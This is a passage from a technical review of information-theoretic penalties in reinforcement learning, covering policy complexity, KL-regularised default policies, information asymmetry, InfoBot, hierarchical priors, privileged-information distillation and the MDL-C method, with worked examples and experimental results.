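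*The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* found that people's policy complexity does not rise steadily with the number of images they have to remember. If a roughly fixed capacity is spread over more images, each image gets less of it and the bias should grow. Lai and Gershman then tested this by reanalysing an experiment with 40 people. They found the bias at every number of images, but it grew only slightly as the number increased, and perhaps not steadily.

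Policy complexity alone does not explain response times, since in some conditions people responded faster as they learned even though complexity rose. Lai and Gershman therefore model response time with two quantities: the log ratio of the chosen action's probability in the current state to its average probability across states, and the entropy of the policy in the current state. Entropy falls as people become more certain, which can explain the faster responses. Their model comparison is limited because several versions of the compression model fitted the data about equally well, so they chose between them by how well each reproduced the course of learning.

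Later work has applied the theory to larger sets of actions and to the brain. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* proposes that people with many options consider only a sample of them. In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right, and in some blocks one answer earned twice as much water. Dopamine responses were weaker when the policy was more complex. Since dopamine is thought to drive learning from reward, weaker responses could be one way for the brain to penalise policy complexity.

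### MI-SARSA

In September 2026, Wu and Sims put the penalty into SARSA, a simple learning rule that keeps a value for each action in each state. After every step, SARSA moves this value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next action the agent actually takes. The new version, MI-SARSA, replaces the reward r with

r − α · log [ π(a|s) / m(a) ]

and estimates m as a running average of the agent's recent actions. The agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ is a separate temperature. When the values settle, this gives

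π(a|s) ∝ m(a)ʷ · exp( Q(s,a)/(α+τ) ), with w = α/(α+τ)

where Q again leaves out the penalty in the current state. Distral's entropy bonus leads to a policy of the same form. The temperature therefore adds randomness that has nothing to do with the information penalty, and MI-SARSA need not reach the best possible reward–complexity curve.

Wu and Sims tested it in two small grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes and a path along a cliff. They varied α from 0 to 5 and trained 50 agents at each value for 1,000 episodes. Agents with more complex policies earned more reward in both worlds. With a strong penalty, behaviour in most states came close to the default, but the agents still used information about the state when they were near the holes, near the goal or on the narrow path above the cliff. That information was most valuable there because a wrong step could lose a lot of reward.

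Wu and Sims also trained agents on sequences of 20 related maps, with 100 episodes on each. With a stronger penalty, performance dropped less after each change of map, which they interpret as greater robustness, but agents eventually reached a lower return on each map. The drop is measured from late episodes on the old map to early episodes on the new one, so it cannot be large for an agent that has learned little. At high α, some agents even improved across the change because they were still learning when the old map ended. The experiments show that a penalty on policy complexity reduces specialisation, but they give little reason to expect better overall performance from it.

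### Choosing where to be simple

Policy complexity is an average over the states the agent visits, and in a sequence of decisions the agent partly chooses those states. The agent can therefore lower its measured complexity by visiting difficult situations less often, without becoming less capable in them.

Suppose the agent faces the four-state choice once and always gets it right, using 2 bits. If it then waits for nine steps, using a fifth action, its policy complexity falls to 0.67 bits per step. But the sum over the ten steps rises to 6.7 bits, because a default that does not depend on the state must now divide its probability between waiting and the other four actions at every step. A limit on the average would therefore favour the added waiting, while a penalty on the undiscounted sum would discourage it.

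Choosing an easier route can lower both the average and the sum. In a simulation in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011), an agent crosses a partly flooded grid world 40 cells wide, moving one column further with each jump. It can avoid the water by crossing on a strip of land or on either of two paths of lily pads. Jumps from lily pads go astray half the time, so the agent has to watch its position closely and correct its course. On land, several actions are usually equally good.

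An agent that considered only the information needed for the current step was as likely to take the northern lily pads as the land beside them. An agent that also considered future information went by land whenever it could. Both performed equally well, but looking ahead reduced the average information per step by 25%, to 0.78 bits. The agent that looked ahead needed more information only during the first five steps, when it had to steer towards the easy path.

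Fixing p(s) in advance, as Tishby and Polani did, removes the incentive to choose easy states, but it measures information over an assumed state distribution instead of the states the agent actually visits. When van Dijk and Polani assumed that the agent visited every cell equally often, the best policy appeared to need 0.86 bits per step. Measured over the cells the agent actually visited, it needed 1.07 bits. At low information levels, the method also produced policies that used more information but performed worse, which cannot happen on a true reward–complexity curve.

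The average can also be tiny even when the agent makes very specific choices in rare states. If an agent always takes B in one state that it visits once in 1,000 steps, and always takes A elsewhere, its policy complexity is only 0.011 bits per step. In that one state, its divergence from the fitted default is 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. The penalty there still outweighs a small advantage of B over A, but an advantage of more than about 6.9α can justify the exception.

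## Hiding the goal and other information from the default policy

When the default policy ignores the state, an agent incurs a penalty for reacting to anything. Galashov and colleagues avoid this by hiding only some of the agent's observations, such as a robot's destination, from the default policy. They call this information asymmetry. The designer's choice of what to hide determines which behaviour the penalty limits.

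### Averaging over what the default cannot see

At each step, Galashov and colleagues split the history into a visible part d and a hidden part g. The agent policy π(a|d,g) uses both, while the default policy π₀(a|d) uses only d. The hidden part could be the identity of the task, as in Distral, or all of the robot's camera input.

Let p(g|d) be how often the hidden part is g when the visible part is d. The agent's average behaviour given d is then

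m(a|d) = Σ over g of p(g|d) · π(a|d,g)

The expected divergence splits in the same way as it did for policy complexity:

E[ KL(π ‖ π₀) ] = I(g; a | d) + E[ KL(m ‖ π₀) ]

The term I(g; a | d) is the conditional mutual information between the hidden part and the action. It measures how much the action depends on g among histories with the same d. The last term is never negative, so the KL divergence is an upper bound on this information. For a given agent, the information does not depend on the default, so the best default is the one that makes the two equal. This default is m, which averages the agent's behaviour over all histories with the same visible part.

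Suppose a robot reaches a crossing with four exits, and its goal is equally likely to lie behind any of them. If the robot always takes the correct exit, the best default policy without access to the goal gives each exit a probability of 1/4. The KL divergence between the robot's policy and this default is log 4, or 1.39 nats, all of which is information about the goal. In a corridor where every goal requires the same steps, the divergence is zero. If a poorly trained default instead gives each exit at the crossing a probability of only 0.1 and assigns the rest to useless moves, the divergence there rises to 2.30 nats, of which 0.92 come from the default's errors.

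The bound limits only the agent's use of information hidden from the default policy. Once the default policy has learned to imitate the agent, the agent can respond to visible information in arbitrarily complicated ways without a penalty. The bound also does little to limit the agent if the visible information reveals the hidden information.

### Training the two policies together

One neural network represents the agent policy, another represents the default policy, and a third estimates Q. The agent acts for a short stretch, typically ten steps in the robot experiments, and the program computes the agent policy's divergence from the default at each step. The target for Q is the sum of rewards minus penalties over those steps, plus an estimate of what follows.

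Each network then takes a small training step. The agent policy moves towards actions with a high Q and a low divergence, the Q network moves towards its targets, and distillation moves the default policy towards the agent's action probabilities. Galashov and colleagues compute the penalty from a copy of the default policy that they refresh every 50 or 100 updates, so that the agent is not trained against a constantly changing target.

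### Simulated walkers

The first experiments simulated a jumping ball with 3 actuators, a quadruped with 8 and a humanoid with 21. The default policy received only the state of the body (such as joint angles), that state plus part of the task information, or all of the agent's input. The baseline was an agent with ordinary entropy regularisation.

Defaults with limited information sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and the reward was sparse (given only for reaching a goal). The default that received only information about the body gave the largest gains in most of these tasks. When the quadruped had to reach a specified target, the baseline did much worse as the number of targets rose from one to three, while the agent with the body-only default still solved the task reliably. Galashov and colleagues suggest that the default quickly learned to walk, which helped the agent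 explore the floor until it found a target.

The jumping ball gained little from the default policy, probably because its movements had little structure to learn. Dense rewards, which guide the agent at every step, also removed most of the benefit. When the reward rose as the walker approached its target, the quadruped gained nothing from the default. The humanoid learned faster at first and then more slowly, perhaps because a default that had learned to stand held it back from walking to the target. Reducing the default's influence during training worked better than keeping that influence fixed.

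A default policy that receives all the agent's information can copy the agent, so it acts much like an older version of it. To separate this effect from the effect of hiding information, Galashov and colleagues penalised the quadruped for departing from an old copy of its policy, which they refreshed every 100 steps. This also beat the baseline, but the default that received only information about the body did better. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any slowly changing reference. Reversing the KL divergence made no significant difference to learning speed.

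As with the humanoid, the quadruped's divergence was low while it walked between targets and spiked near each target, where it had to stop and turn towards the next one.

The defaults could also help with new tasks. In one such task, the quadruped had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. A default trained on walking to targets sped up learning, one trained on pushing a box helped more, and one that also received information about the box helped most. With the last default, the agent avoided getting stuck at a reward of 10, which it could earn just by walking to a target.

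These experiments show faster learning, but they do not test whether the penalty can limit an agent's final behaviour. In the task with several targets, reaching the right one earned a reward of 60 and the penalty weight α was 0.006, so before discounting, the reward offsets the penalty for 10,000 nats of divergence.

### A default that sees nothing

Galashov and colleagues also used DMLab-30, a set of 30 DeepMind Lab tasks that include navigation, laser tag and following written instructions. They gave the agent 648 actions, covering every combination of movements such as walking, turning and looking up, whereas researchers usually give it nine hand-picked actions. A policy that always takes the same action has a KL divergence of 6.47 nats from a uniform default over the 648 actions.

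They compared a uniform default policy with three learned ones. The first received the current image and the previous action, the second received only past actions, and the third received no input and gave each action a fixed probability. All three did better than the uniform default. The one with no input did surprisingly well, and the one that received only past actions did slightly worse than the other two.

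The default policy with no inputs learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. Relative to this default, moving forward adds about 1.95 nats less to the log ratio than moving backward, whereas a uniform default treats the two alike. The learned default also favoured right turns, which may help an agent follow walls through an unfamiliar maze. With the nine hand-picked actions, learning the default brought no gain. Much of the benefit in these tasks therefore came from learning which actions are generally useful, rather than from separating general behaviour from goal-directed behaviour.

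### How the visible information changes the default

In *Behavior Priors*, Tirumala and colleagues used a similar task to compare several choices of what information the default policy could see. A simulated four-legged ant had to push a box to one target and walk to another. The reward was 10 for each part and a further 50 for completing both. Most agents easily learned to walk to the target, but many never discovered the reward for moving the box.

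The defaults behaved very differently when they acted alone:

| What the default sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| Body | Wanders without direction |
| Body and box | Walks to the box and pushes it around |
| Body and targets | Walks towards the targets |

The agent learned fastest with the default that saw the body and the box. In three other tasks, defaults with partial information also did better than those with full information. Defaults that saw only the body tended to work best in tasks that involved only walking. Tirumala and colleagues note that the best default depends on the task. If pushing the box brought a negative reward, for instance, the default that walks towards the targets might be better.

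The same choice determines what counts as task-specific control. An agent that pushes the box is penalised heavily if the default policy has learned only to wander, but very little if the default already pushes the box. The default that made learning fastest would therefore be the wrong one for a designer who wanted to limit interference with the box.

A default's memory matters as well as its current observations. In another of their tasks, a moving point had to visit targets in sequences where the next target depended on the previous two. The defaults saw where all the targets were but not which one came next. A default without memory visited the targets about equally often, while one with memory learned which sequences were likely and so could predict some of the withheld information. On a new task with a fixed, fairly likely sequence of four targets, the default with memory earned an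 average of 82 acting alone, and the one without earned 34.

### InfoBot and the latent bottleneck

An agent can also have a narrow internal channel through which all information about the goal must pass. *InfoBot* (Goyal, Islam and colleagues, 2019) splits the agent into two parts. An encoder maps the state s and the goal g to a latent variable z, a set of numbers that acts as the channel. A decoder then uses z and s, but not g, to select the action.

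The training objective penalises the information about the goal in the message. Since the goal affects the action only through z, the data-processing inequality gives

I(a; g | s) ≤ I(z; g | s) ≤ E[ KL( p(z|s,g) ‖ q(z) ) ]

where p(z|s,g) is the encoder's distribution and q is a fixed normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. (The paper prints the second inequality the wrong way round, but trains on the correct objective.) The normal distribution takes the place of a default policy, although it applies to messages instead of actions.

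The penalty can exceed the amount of goal information the agent uses. In the corridor, the encoder might send the full identity of the goal and the decoder might not use it. The actions would then contain no information about the goal, but the agent would still incur a penalty. Training therefore favours an encoder that sends information only where the decoder needs it. Goyal and colleagues call these places decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the top bar, the junction is the only decision state.

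In two tests, the penalty helped agents cope with larger environments than those they trained in. In the first, an agent had to find an object in one of several connected rooms. The agent with the penalty succeeded 81% of the time in medium rooms and 61% in large ones, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard agent. An agent with the same two-part network but no penalty managed only 44% and 24%, so the gain came from the penalty rather than the architecture. In the second test, an agent trained with the penalty on two-room mazes solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while the standard agent solved less than half. The agent with the penalty had learned to follow walls, which works in mazes of any size.

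The second half of InfoBot uses the divergence as a reward instead of a penalty. Goyal and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a new agent, with no penalty for using the goal. The reward shrinks with repeated visits to the same state. The new agent therefore seeks out decision states, from which it can reach unexplored areas. In mazes with three rooms, it succeeded 90% of the time, slightly less than the 95% of two standard exploration methods. With five rooms, it succeeded 85% of the time, while the best alternative fell to 54%.

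### Splitting the penalty between two levels

*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) gives both the agent and the default policy two levels. The high level πᴴ chooses a latent variable z, which acts as an abstract command, and the low level πᴸ turns z and its own observations into movements. The agent's high level receives information about the task, but neither level of the default does. Besides z, the agent's low level receives only observations of the body and sometimes of objects such as a box.

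Computing the divergence between the final actions would require adding up every value of z that could have produced them. The training uses an upper bound instead:

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ KL( πᴴ ‖ π₀ᴴ ) + E[ KL( πᴸ ‖ π₀ᴸ given z ) ]

By the chain rule, the right side is the divergence between the joint distributions of commands and actions. Ignoring the commands cannot increase this divergence, so the left side is never larger than the right.

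In most of the experiments, the agent and the default share the same low level. The second term is then always zero, and the agent incurs a penalty only for its choice of commands. If the default for z is a normal distribution with variance 1, the agent adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when it shifts the mean by one standard deviation. The penalty is the same whether the low level turns the shift into a slightly longer stride or a hard push against the box. If every task rewards pushing the box, a low level that sees the box can learn to push it whatever the command. The agent would then incur no penalty for a skill it learned entirely from the reward.

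Sharing the low level has the opposite effect if the designer freezes it before training on a new task. The agent can then combine existing skills but cannot learn new movements. Tirumala and colleagues demonstrated this with an ant that had learned to walk to targets and then had to cross a corridor with a gap of varying width. Walking was enough only for the narrow gaps. An agent with its own low level, which could depart from the default's low level at a penalty, learned to jump and scored higher.

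### Why a second level can help

A second level also lets the default represent several distinct choices. Suppose the agent has to steer left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that the default does not receive as input, and its actions have a standard deviation of 0.1. If both directions are equally likely, the best default has a peak at each of them, and the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the default is restricted to a single normal distribution, the best one is centred at 0, an action the agent never takes, and the divergence rises to 2.31 nats. The extra 1.61 nats come from the default's limited form, not from greater use of the light.

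Box-pushing experiments showed a similar difference. The average divergence between agent and default was 11.35 with a single-level default and 2.64 with a two-level one. The 2019 paper and *Behavior Priors* both give these figures, but for different versions of the task. In the 2019 experiments, agents with two-level defaults also learned at least as fast as those with single-level defaults, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks.

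The results on transfer to new tasks were more mixed. Two-level defaults sped up learning when the number of targets grew or when the agent had to push two boxes together instead of moving them to targets. Single-level defaults slowed learning in the box-pushing task, partly because some of them had been poor from the start. However, when the ant had to visit targets in sequence, two-level defaults had no advantage. Among the defaults without memory, the single-level one worked better for the new sequence, and Tirumala and colleagues could not explain why.

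The high level can also be reused with a different body. Tirumala and colleagues transferred it from an ant's policy to a quadruped with 12 actuators and trained a new low level. Staying close to the high-level default gave the quadruped a learning signal at every step, and this combination worked better than learning from scratch.

### Too little or too much information

A default policy needs enough inputs to represent a skill, but additional inputs can make it less useful in new situations. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues, 2022) proves that with more inputs, a default can on average match the agent's behaviour more closely. It also proves that adding inputs can increase but never reduce the KL divergence between the default's inputs in training and its inputs in the new task, because discarding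 information never increases a divergence.

Salter and colleagues tested the trade-off in two simulated environments. In one, the agent had to travel along corridors in a given order. In the other, a robot had to stack blocks, placing only lighter blocks on heavier ones. Scripted experts demonstrated sequences of two corridors or two blocks. The researchers trained a single two-level policy on these demonstrations, along with several high-level defaults that imitated it from different amounts of history. They then froze the low level and the defaults and trained a new high level on each new task. The table shows the average returns and, for the corridors, each default's divergence from the agent at the end of the original training.

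| What the high-level default sees | Divergence in training | Two corridors (expert: 1) | Four corridors (expert: 8) | Four blocks (expert: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 0.81 | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| One step of history | 0.22 | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps | 0.12 | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps | 0.11 | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Learned selection from twenty steps | 0.16 | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |
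| No default | – | 0.00 | 2.30 | 0.00 |

The default policy that received only the current observation had no information about which way the agent had been going. The one that received twenty steps matched the agent most closely in training, but was much less useful afterwards than one that received a single step. A low divergence on the training tasks is therefore poor evidence that a default policy has learned reusable behaviour.

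Salter and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar inputs were the cause by repeating the transfer with a high level that started from the earlier training, so that the default's inputs would be more familiar at first. This generally helped most when the default received a long history, as expected from the theory. The pattern was much weaker in the task with four corridors, where the agent received a reward for every half corridor and depended less on the default.

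Their own method, APES, gave the best results. It learns how much weight to give each part of the history and is rewarded for concentrating on a few parts. It mostly attended to recent actions, but in corridors it also used the latest observation, which shows when the agent has reached the end. APES penalises using many inputs as well as diverging from the default policy, but its purpose is transfer, and a default that attends to only a few inputs can still encode a complicated skill.

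Another comparison tested whether the two levels were necessary. With one step of history, a single-level default scored 0.06 in the task with two corridors, because it could not represent several directions at an intersection. A two-level default scored 0.75 when the penalty applied to the final actions and 0.80 when it applied to the commands. The default's ability to represent distinct options made the difference, and other ways of providing that ability might make the hierarchy unnecessary.

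### Informed teachers and restricted students

Recent work on robots and language models often uses the same arrangement for a different purpose. A teacher trains with information that will be unavailable later, and a student without that information learns to imitate the teacher. The student corresponds to the default policy, but developers want to use the student rather than the teacher.

A teacher that relies too heavily on its extra information is hard to imitate. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) gives the example of a robot whose teacher knows the distances to nearby obstacles, while the student sees only camera images. The method penalises the teacher's reward by the KL divergence between the teacher and an approximation of the student, so the teacher learns behaviour that the student can reproduce. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains a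 single language model in both roles. The teacher sees the extra information and earns reward while staying close to the student, which learns from the teacher's attempts. Galashov and colleagues use nearly the same training loop.

Other methods imitate the teacher without such a penalty, with varying results. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which giving the teacher extra information made reasoning models up to 17% worse, although the same information helped models trained only to follow instructions. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) warns that an informed teacher may take shortcuts that the student cannot. It proves that a suitable teacher is the student's own policy reweighted by the exponential of each action's value, the same form as the KL-penalised optimum.

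*PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a student learns nothing by imitating a perfect teacher. The task is to write a string of identical bits, and the student starts by choosing each bit at random. The teacher sees the last bit of an attempt by the student and recommends that bit at every position, so it always succeeds when used alone. But the student sees only the earlier bits of its own random attempt, and given those, the recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The student already chooses bits with those probabilities, so imitation doesn't change its policy. The divergence is log 2 at each position, all of it due to the information hidden from the student.

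The outcome depends on whose trajectories the default policy learns from. In the training loop of Galashov and colleagues, it learns from the agent's. It would be trained on strings in which every bit matched the first, so it would learn to repeat the first bit and solve the task without access to the hidden bit.

Averaging the behaviour of informed agents can also omit the actions an uninformed agent needs to find the missing information. In an example in *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher receives the relevant crop of an image, so it never asks for a closer look. A student that imitates the teacher never learns to ask either, and earns at most 1/2 on a task where inspecting the image first would earn more. If the student is instead penalised for diverging from the teacher, any chance of inspecting the image makes the penalty infinite.

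## When the default policy learns the task, and how its own complexity can be penalised

A default policy that never receives the goal can still learn how to reach every goal the agent trains on. The agent's first few moves in an episode often reveal which goal applies, and the default can then predict what the agent will do, so the agent incurs little further penalty. Hiding the goal therefore does not keep complicated behaviour out of the default. Researchers have responded by penalising the complexity of the default itself, or by rewarding behaviour that a model can easily predict.

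### The best default without the task label

Suppose task w comes up with probability p(w), and the agent follows the policy π_w in that task. The environment responds to actions in the same way in every task. The default receives the whole history x of the episode so far, but not w. As before, the best default averages the agent's behaviour over whatever the default cannot see. When only the task is hidden, Tirumala and colleagues show that this average is

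π₀(a|x) = Σ_w p(w|x) · π_w(a|x)

where p(w|x) is the posterior probability of task w, meaning how likely that task is given everything that has happened in the episode. If this default acts alone, it produces the same distribution of trajectories as someone who picks a task at random and follows that task's policy to the end.

The posterior is usually too hard to compute, but computing it is unnecessary. Distillation on the agent's behaviour in all the tasks pushes the default towards the same mixture. A default with enough memory and capacity therefore learns to infer the task without being explicitly trained to do so.

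The mixture puts a limit on the trajectory KL. The probability that the default gives to a whole trajectory τ, leaving out the environment's own factors, is

π₀(τ) = Σ_v p(v) · π_v(τ) ≥ p(w) · π_w(τ)

because the sum contains the term for task w and no term is negative. The log ratio of π_w(τ) to π₀(τ) is then at most ln(1/p(w)) for every trajectory, and so is its average:

trajectory KL in task w ≤ ln(1/p(w))

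Averaging the right side over the tasks gives the entropy of the task distribution, which is at most ln n for n tasks. The average divergence equals the mutual information between the task and the trajectory, which reaches that entropy only if the task can always be identified from the trajectory.

With 1,000 equally likely goals, the limit is 6.9 nats. The inequality of Gerchinovitz and colleagues gave the same figure as the minimum for an agent that always reaches its goal. Such an agent's average divergence from the best default is therefore exactly 6.9 nats, whether each goal is one step away or takes a thousand precise movements to reach. For a task that comes up once in a million episodes, the divergence is at most 13.8 nats. At α = 0.04, this gives a penalty of 0.55, which is smaller than a reward of 1.

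The limit also holds if the environment responds differently in different tasks. Its responses then supply some of the evidence about the task, and the agent incurs no penalty for that evidence.

Each new piece of hidden information that arrives during the episode can add to the total divergence, which is why the simulated humanoid's divergence spiked each time a new target appeared. If a humanoid walks to 20 targets in turn, each drawn at random from eight, the total can reach 20 · ln 8, or 41.6 nats. This total depends on the number of choices, not on how much balance and coordination each walk takes.

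### A corridor with two goals

An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Its goal is ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right with equal probability, and it always walks straight there. The table gives the agent's trajectory KL relative to the best default policy of each kind, for goals ten steps away and a thousand steps away.

| What the default sees | Goal ten steps away (nats) | Goal a thousand steps away (nats) |
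|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.93 | 693 |
| The agent's position | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The agent's previous action | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The goal | 0 | 0 |

A default policy with no input has to give each direction a probability of one half at every step, so every step adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL penalty. A default that receives the position also gives each direction one half at the first step. But only agents with a goal on the left are ever to the left of the middle, so after one step the default predicts all the remaining moves with certainty. The previous action gives the same information.

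Position is enough here only because the two routes never meet again. Suppose the agent has to step out to one side and return to the middle five times, always on the side the task specifies. If the default is conditioned only on position, the side is uncertain at each of the five departures, for a total of 3.47 nats. If the default also stores the first departure in memory, the side is uncertain only once, for a total of 0.69 nats.

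What the default policy sees has a large effect on how often the agent reaches the goal. Suppose each episode in the short corridor ends after ten steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and α = 0.2. With the default that sees nothing, the best agent policy reaches the goal in 13% of episodes. With the default that sees the position, the agent and the default settle at a joint optimum where the agent reaches the goal in 99.3% of episodes. Doubling both the distance and the time limit lowers the success rate to 0.014% with the first default but does not change it with the second.

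The behaviour can also be far more intricate than walking. If each half of the corridor is replaced with a maze that takes a thousand moves, each requiring one particular action out of a hundred, an agent that solves one of the mazes has a divergence of 4,605 nats from a uniform default. Once the default has learned both mazes, the divergence falls to 0.69 nats. The solution is as complex as before, but the default now contains all of it, so the agent is penalised only for selecting one of the two learned behaviours, however intricate they are.

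The default takes time to learn the task, and the penalty can restrain the agent in the meantime. Before the default has learned the maze, an agent with α = 0.2 and a reward of 1 would almost never solve it. However, intermediate rewards can let the agent improve in small steps, and the default then copies each one. Starting with a low α and raising it later would have the same problem, because the default might already contain the solution by then. With a single task, this process is Distral's collapse, in which the default becomes a copy of the agent.

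### Penalising the default's description length

Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, propose MDL-C, which penalises the default policy's complexity. The default policy receives the same inputs as the agent policy, including the goal, and has to learn which of them to ignore.

The method applies the minimum description length principle, a version of Occam's razor from information theory. The principle selects the hypothesis H that minimises a two-part code for some data D:

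L(D|H) + L(H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data given the hypothesis. In its ideal form, the principle is to choose the shortest computer program that reproduces the data, but no algorithm can find that program in general. In MDL-C, the data are the actions that optimal policies take in a family of tasks, and the hypothesis is the default policy. L(D|H) corresponds to the KL divergence of those policies from the default.

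The weights of a neural network are real numbers, and writing them down exactly would take infinitely many bits. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore use the variational code, which describes each weight only as precisely as it needs to be. Instead of one set of weights θ, they train a probability distribution ν over possible weights. The default minimises

E over θ from ν [ KL(π* ‖ π₀ with weights θ) ] + KL(ν ‖ p)

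averaged over tasks and states, where π* is a task's optimal policy and p is a prior, a distribution over weights that stays fixed. The second term is the description length. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions adds little to it.

The prior determines which networks count as simple. MDL-C draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation z, whose own prior density is proportional to 1/|z|. The resulting prior on the weights has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, so it favours networks in which most weights are negligible and a few are large. MDL-C trains the network with variational dropout, which multiplies the activations by random noise and favours as much noise as possible without making the predictions much worse. Any connection whose signal is lost in the noise can then be removed.

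A preference for small weights also keeps the default from fitting too closely to the tasks it has seen when there are only a few. Suppose tasks come in groups, and the optimal weights within a group scatter around a common centre. Let β be the squared distance between solutions within a group, as a fraction of the squared distance between solutions overall. After a single task, the best guess for the group's centre is 1 − β times that task's weights, so with β = 0.2 a weight of 5 becomes 4. In practice β is unknown, but Moskovitz and colleagues prove that with more than four weights, their prior still gives a guess with a lower expected squared error than the unshrunken weights. The proof assumes that the weights vary independently and follow normal distributions, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

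The training loop has three steps:

1. Draw a task and train a new agent policy on it, with a KL penalty relative to defaults sampled from ν.
2. Add the trained policy's action probabilities to a permanent dataset.
3. Refit ν to the whole dataset, including the penalty for description length.

The theory reverses the direction of the agent's KL penalty, as the earlier analysis of majority-vote defaults did. When tasks alternate from episode to episode, the method uses the usual direction and stores only high-return episodes.

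### What the description-length penalty guarantees

Moskovitz and colleagues compare the defaults that MDL-C uses over K tasks with the best single ν in hindsight. Let D be the description length of that best ν in nats, and let ε be the smallest probability that any default gives to an optimal action. On average, MDL-C's defaults diverge from the optimal policies by at most

(D + 1) · ln(1/ε) / √K

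more than the best ν does. This excess approaches zero as the number of tasks grows, and it shrinks faster if a simple default fits the tasks well.

With deterministic optimal policies, the divergence in a state cannot exceed ln(1/ε), so the guarantee is informative only if the number of tasks K is larger than (D + 1)². If the best default takes 100 nats to describe, K must be more than 10,000. Moskovitz and colleagues also derive a bound on how quickly the agent learns each new task. The derivation omits the divergence that remains under the best ν, so the bound holds only where a single default can match every task's optimal policy.

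Penalising the default's description length does not stop it from learning an intricate behaviour that the agent repeats. In the maze with a thousand moves, if the correct moves follow no pattern, writing them down takes 4,605 nats, the same as the divergence from a uniform default in one episode. With an ideal code, learning the route therefore reduces the total divergence by more than it adds to the description length as soon as the dataset contains two such episodes. If the moves follow a simple rule, the description is shorter and the default benefits from learning the route even sooner. A neural network's less efficient encoding would delay the learning but not prevent it, as would giving the description length more weight.

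MDL-C is designed to work this way. The MDL-C paper gives the example of a tennis stroke, an intricate combination of movements that becomes automatic with enough practice. The description-length penalty keeps behaviour out of the default policy if it is too rare to justify its description or depends on details the default has learned to ignore. The agent then incurs a KL penalty each time it behaves in these ways. The agent policy has no description-length penalty and can be as complicated as its network allows.

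### MDL-C in grid worlds and simulated robots

The first experiments used a grid world of four connected rooms, where the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for touching a wall. In one test, goals appeared in two of the rooms for 20,000 episodes and then only in the other two. In the other test, the agent received a signal marking which of two corners held the reward, and after 8,000 episodes it began to mark the wrong corner. The experimenters reset the agent policy between phases but kept the default policy.

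The table shows cumulative regret (the total reward lost compared with an optimal agent) in the second phase, in thousands, with standard errors.

| Method | New goals | Reversed signal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, no learned default | 125 ± 18 | 88 ± 16 |
| Learned default, no complexity penalty | 177 ± 11 | 104 ± 22 |
| Complexity penalty on the agent, no default | 148 ± 19 | 82 ± 20 |
| Default with the goal hidden by hand | 123 ± 25 | 77 ± 29 |
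| MDL-C | 108 ± 24 | 51 ± 17 |

MDL-C had the lowest regret in both tests, though its lead over hiding the goal from the default by hand is within the margin of error. The default without a complexity penalty did worst, because it had copied the agent's behaviour in the first phase so closely that its divergence from the agent was near zero everywhere. MDL-C's default also received the goal, but learned to ignore it and the previous reward. It used the agent's position and last action to predict the agent's next move, which was usually towards the nearest door. It diverged most from the agent in the doorways, where the right direction depends most on the goal.

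A complexity penalty can keep the KL penalty from vanishing even when the default policy receives the task label. The experiments do not show that the KL penalty then restricts the agent much, since α was 0.1 and the undiscounted reward for reaching the goal could offset 500 nats of KL.

Moskovitz and colleagues also trained simulated robots in two families of tasks. A two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and a cart had to balance a pole or swing it upright, with frequent or sparse rewards. When the tasks came one after another, MDL-C learned the hardest task in each family faster if it had already trained on the others. A default policy without the complexity penalty copied the behaviour from the previous task, and after a balancing task its agent never learned to swing the pole up. The evidence for these sequential results is in learning curves, because the paper's table mostly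 repeats the grid-world figures, apparently by mistake.

When the tasks alternated between episodes, MDL-C's regret was 6% lower than that of an agent without a learned default in the pole tasks and 10% lower in the walker tasks. Compared with hiding the task label by hand, MDL-C reduced regret by 4% in the pole tasks and 13% in the walker tasks. No method solved the sparse swing-up task in this setting.

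The larger gain with the walker may be related to inferring the task. MDL-C's default policy ignored both the task label and several velocity measurements. A walker's speed is a good clue to whether its task is to stand, walk or run, so a default that receives the speed can partly infer the task even when the label is hidden. Moskovitz and colleagues describe such inputs as spurious information that a designer would struggle to identify in advance. When they manually hid the same inputs from an ordinary default, it improved but still did not match MDL-C, so the complexity penalty must do more than select inputs.

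If variational dropout starts too early, it can remove so many connections that the network fails to learn. In the robot experiments, the penalty on description length therefore stayed at zero for the first 70% of training, then rose to full strength by the 80% mark.

### Habits as compressed behaviour

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, use MDL-C as a model of the mind. Dual-process theories distinguish between fast, automatic behaviour and slower, deliberate control. In the model, the default supplies the automatic responses, and the agent policy follows or overrides them. The two policies are identical recurrent networks, which have memory, and they receive the same inputs. The agent maximises

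E[R] − λ · [ L(π₀) + L(π|π₀) ]

where R is the total reward, λ sets the strength of both penalties, L(π₀) is the default's description length and L(π|π₀) is the agent's divergence from it.

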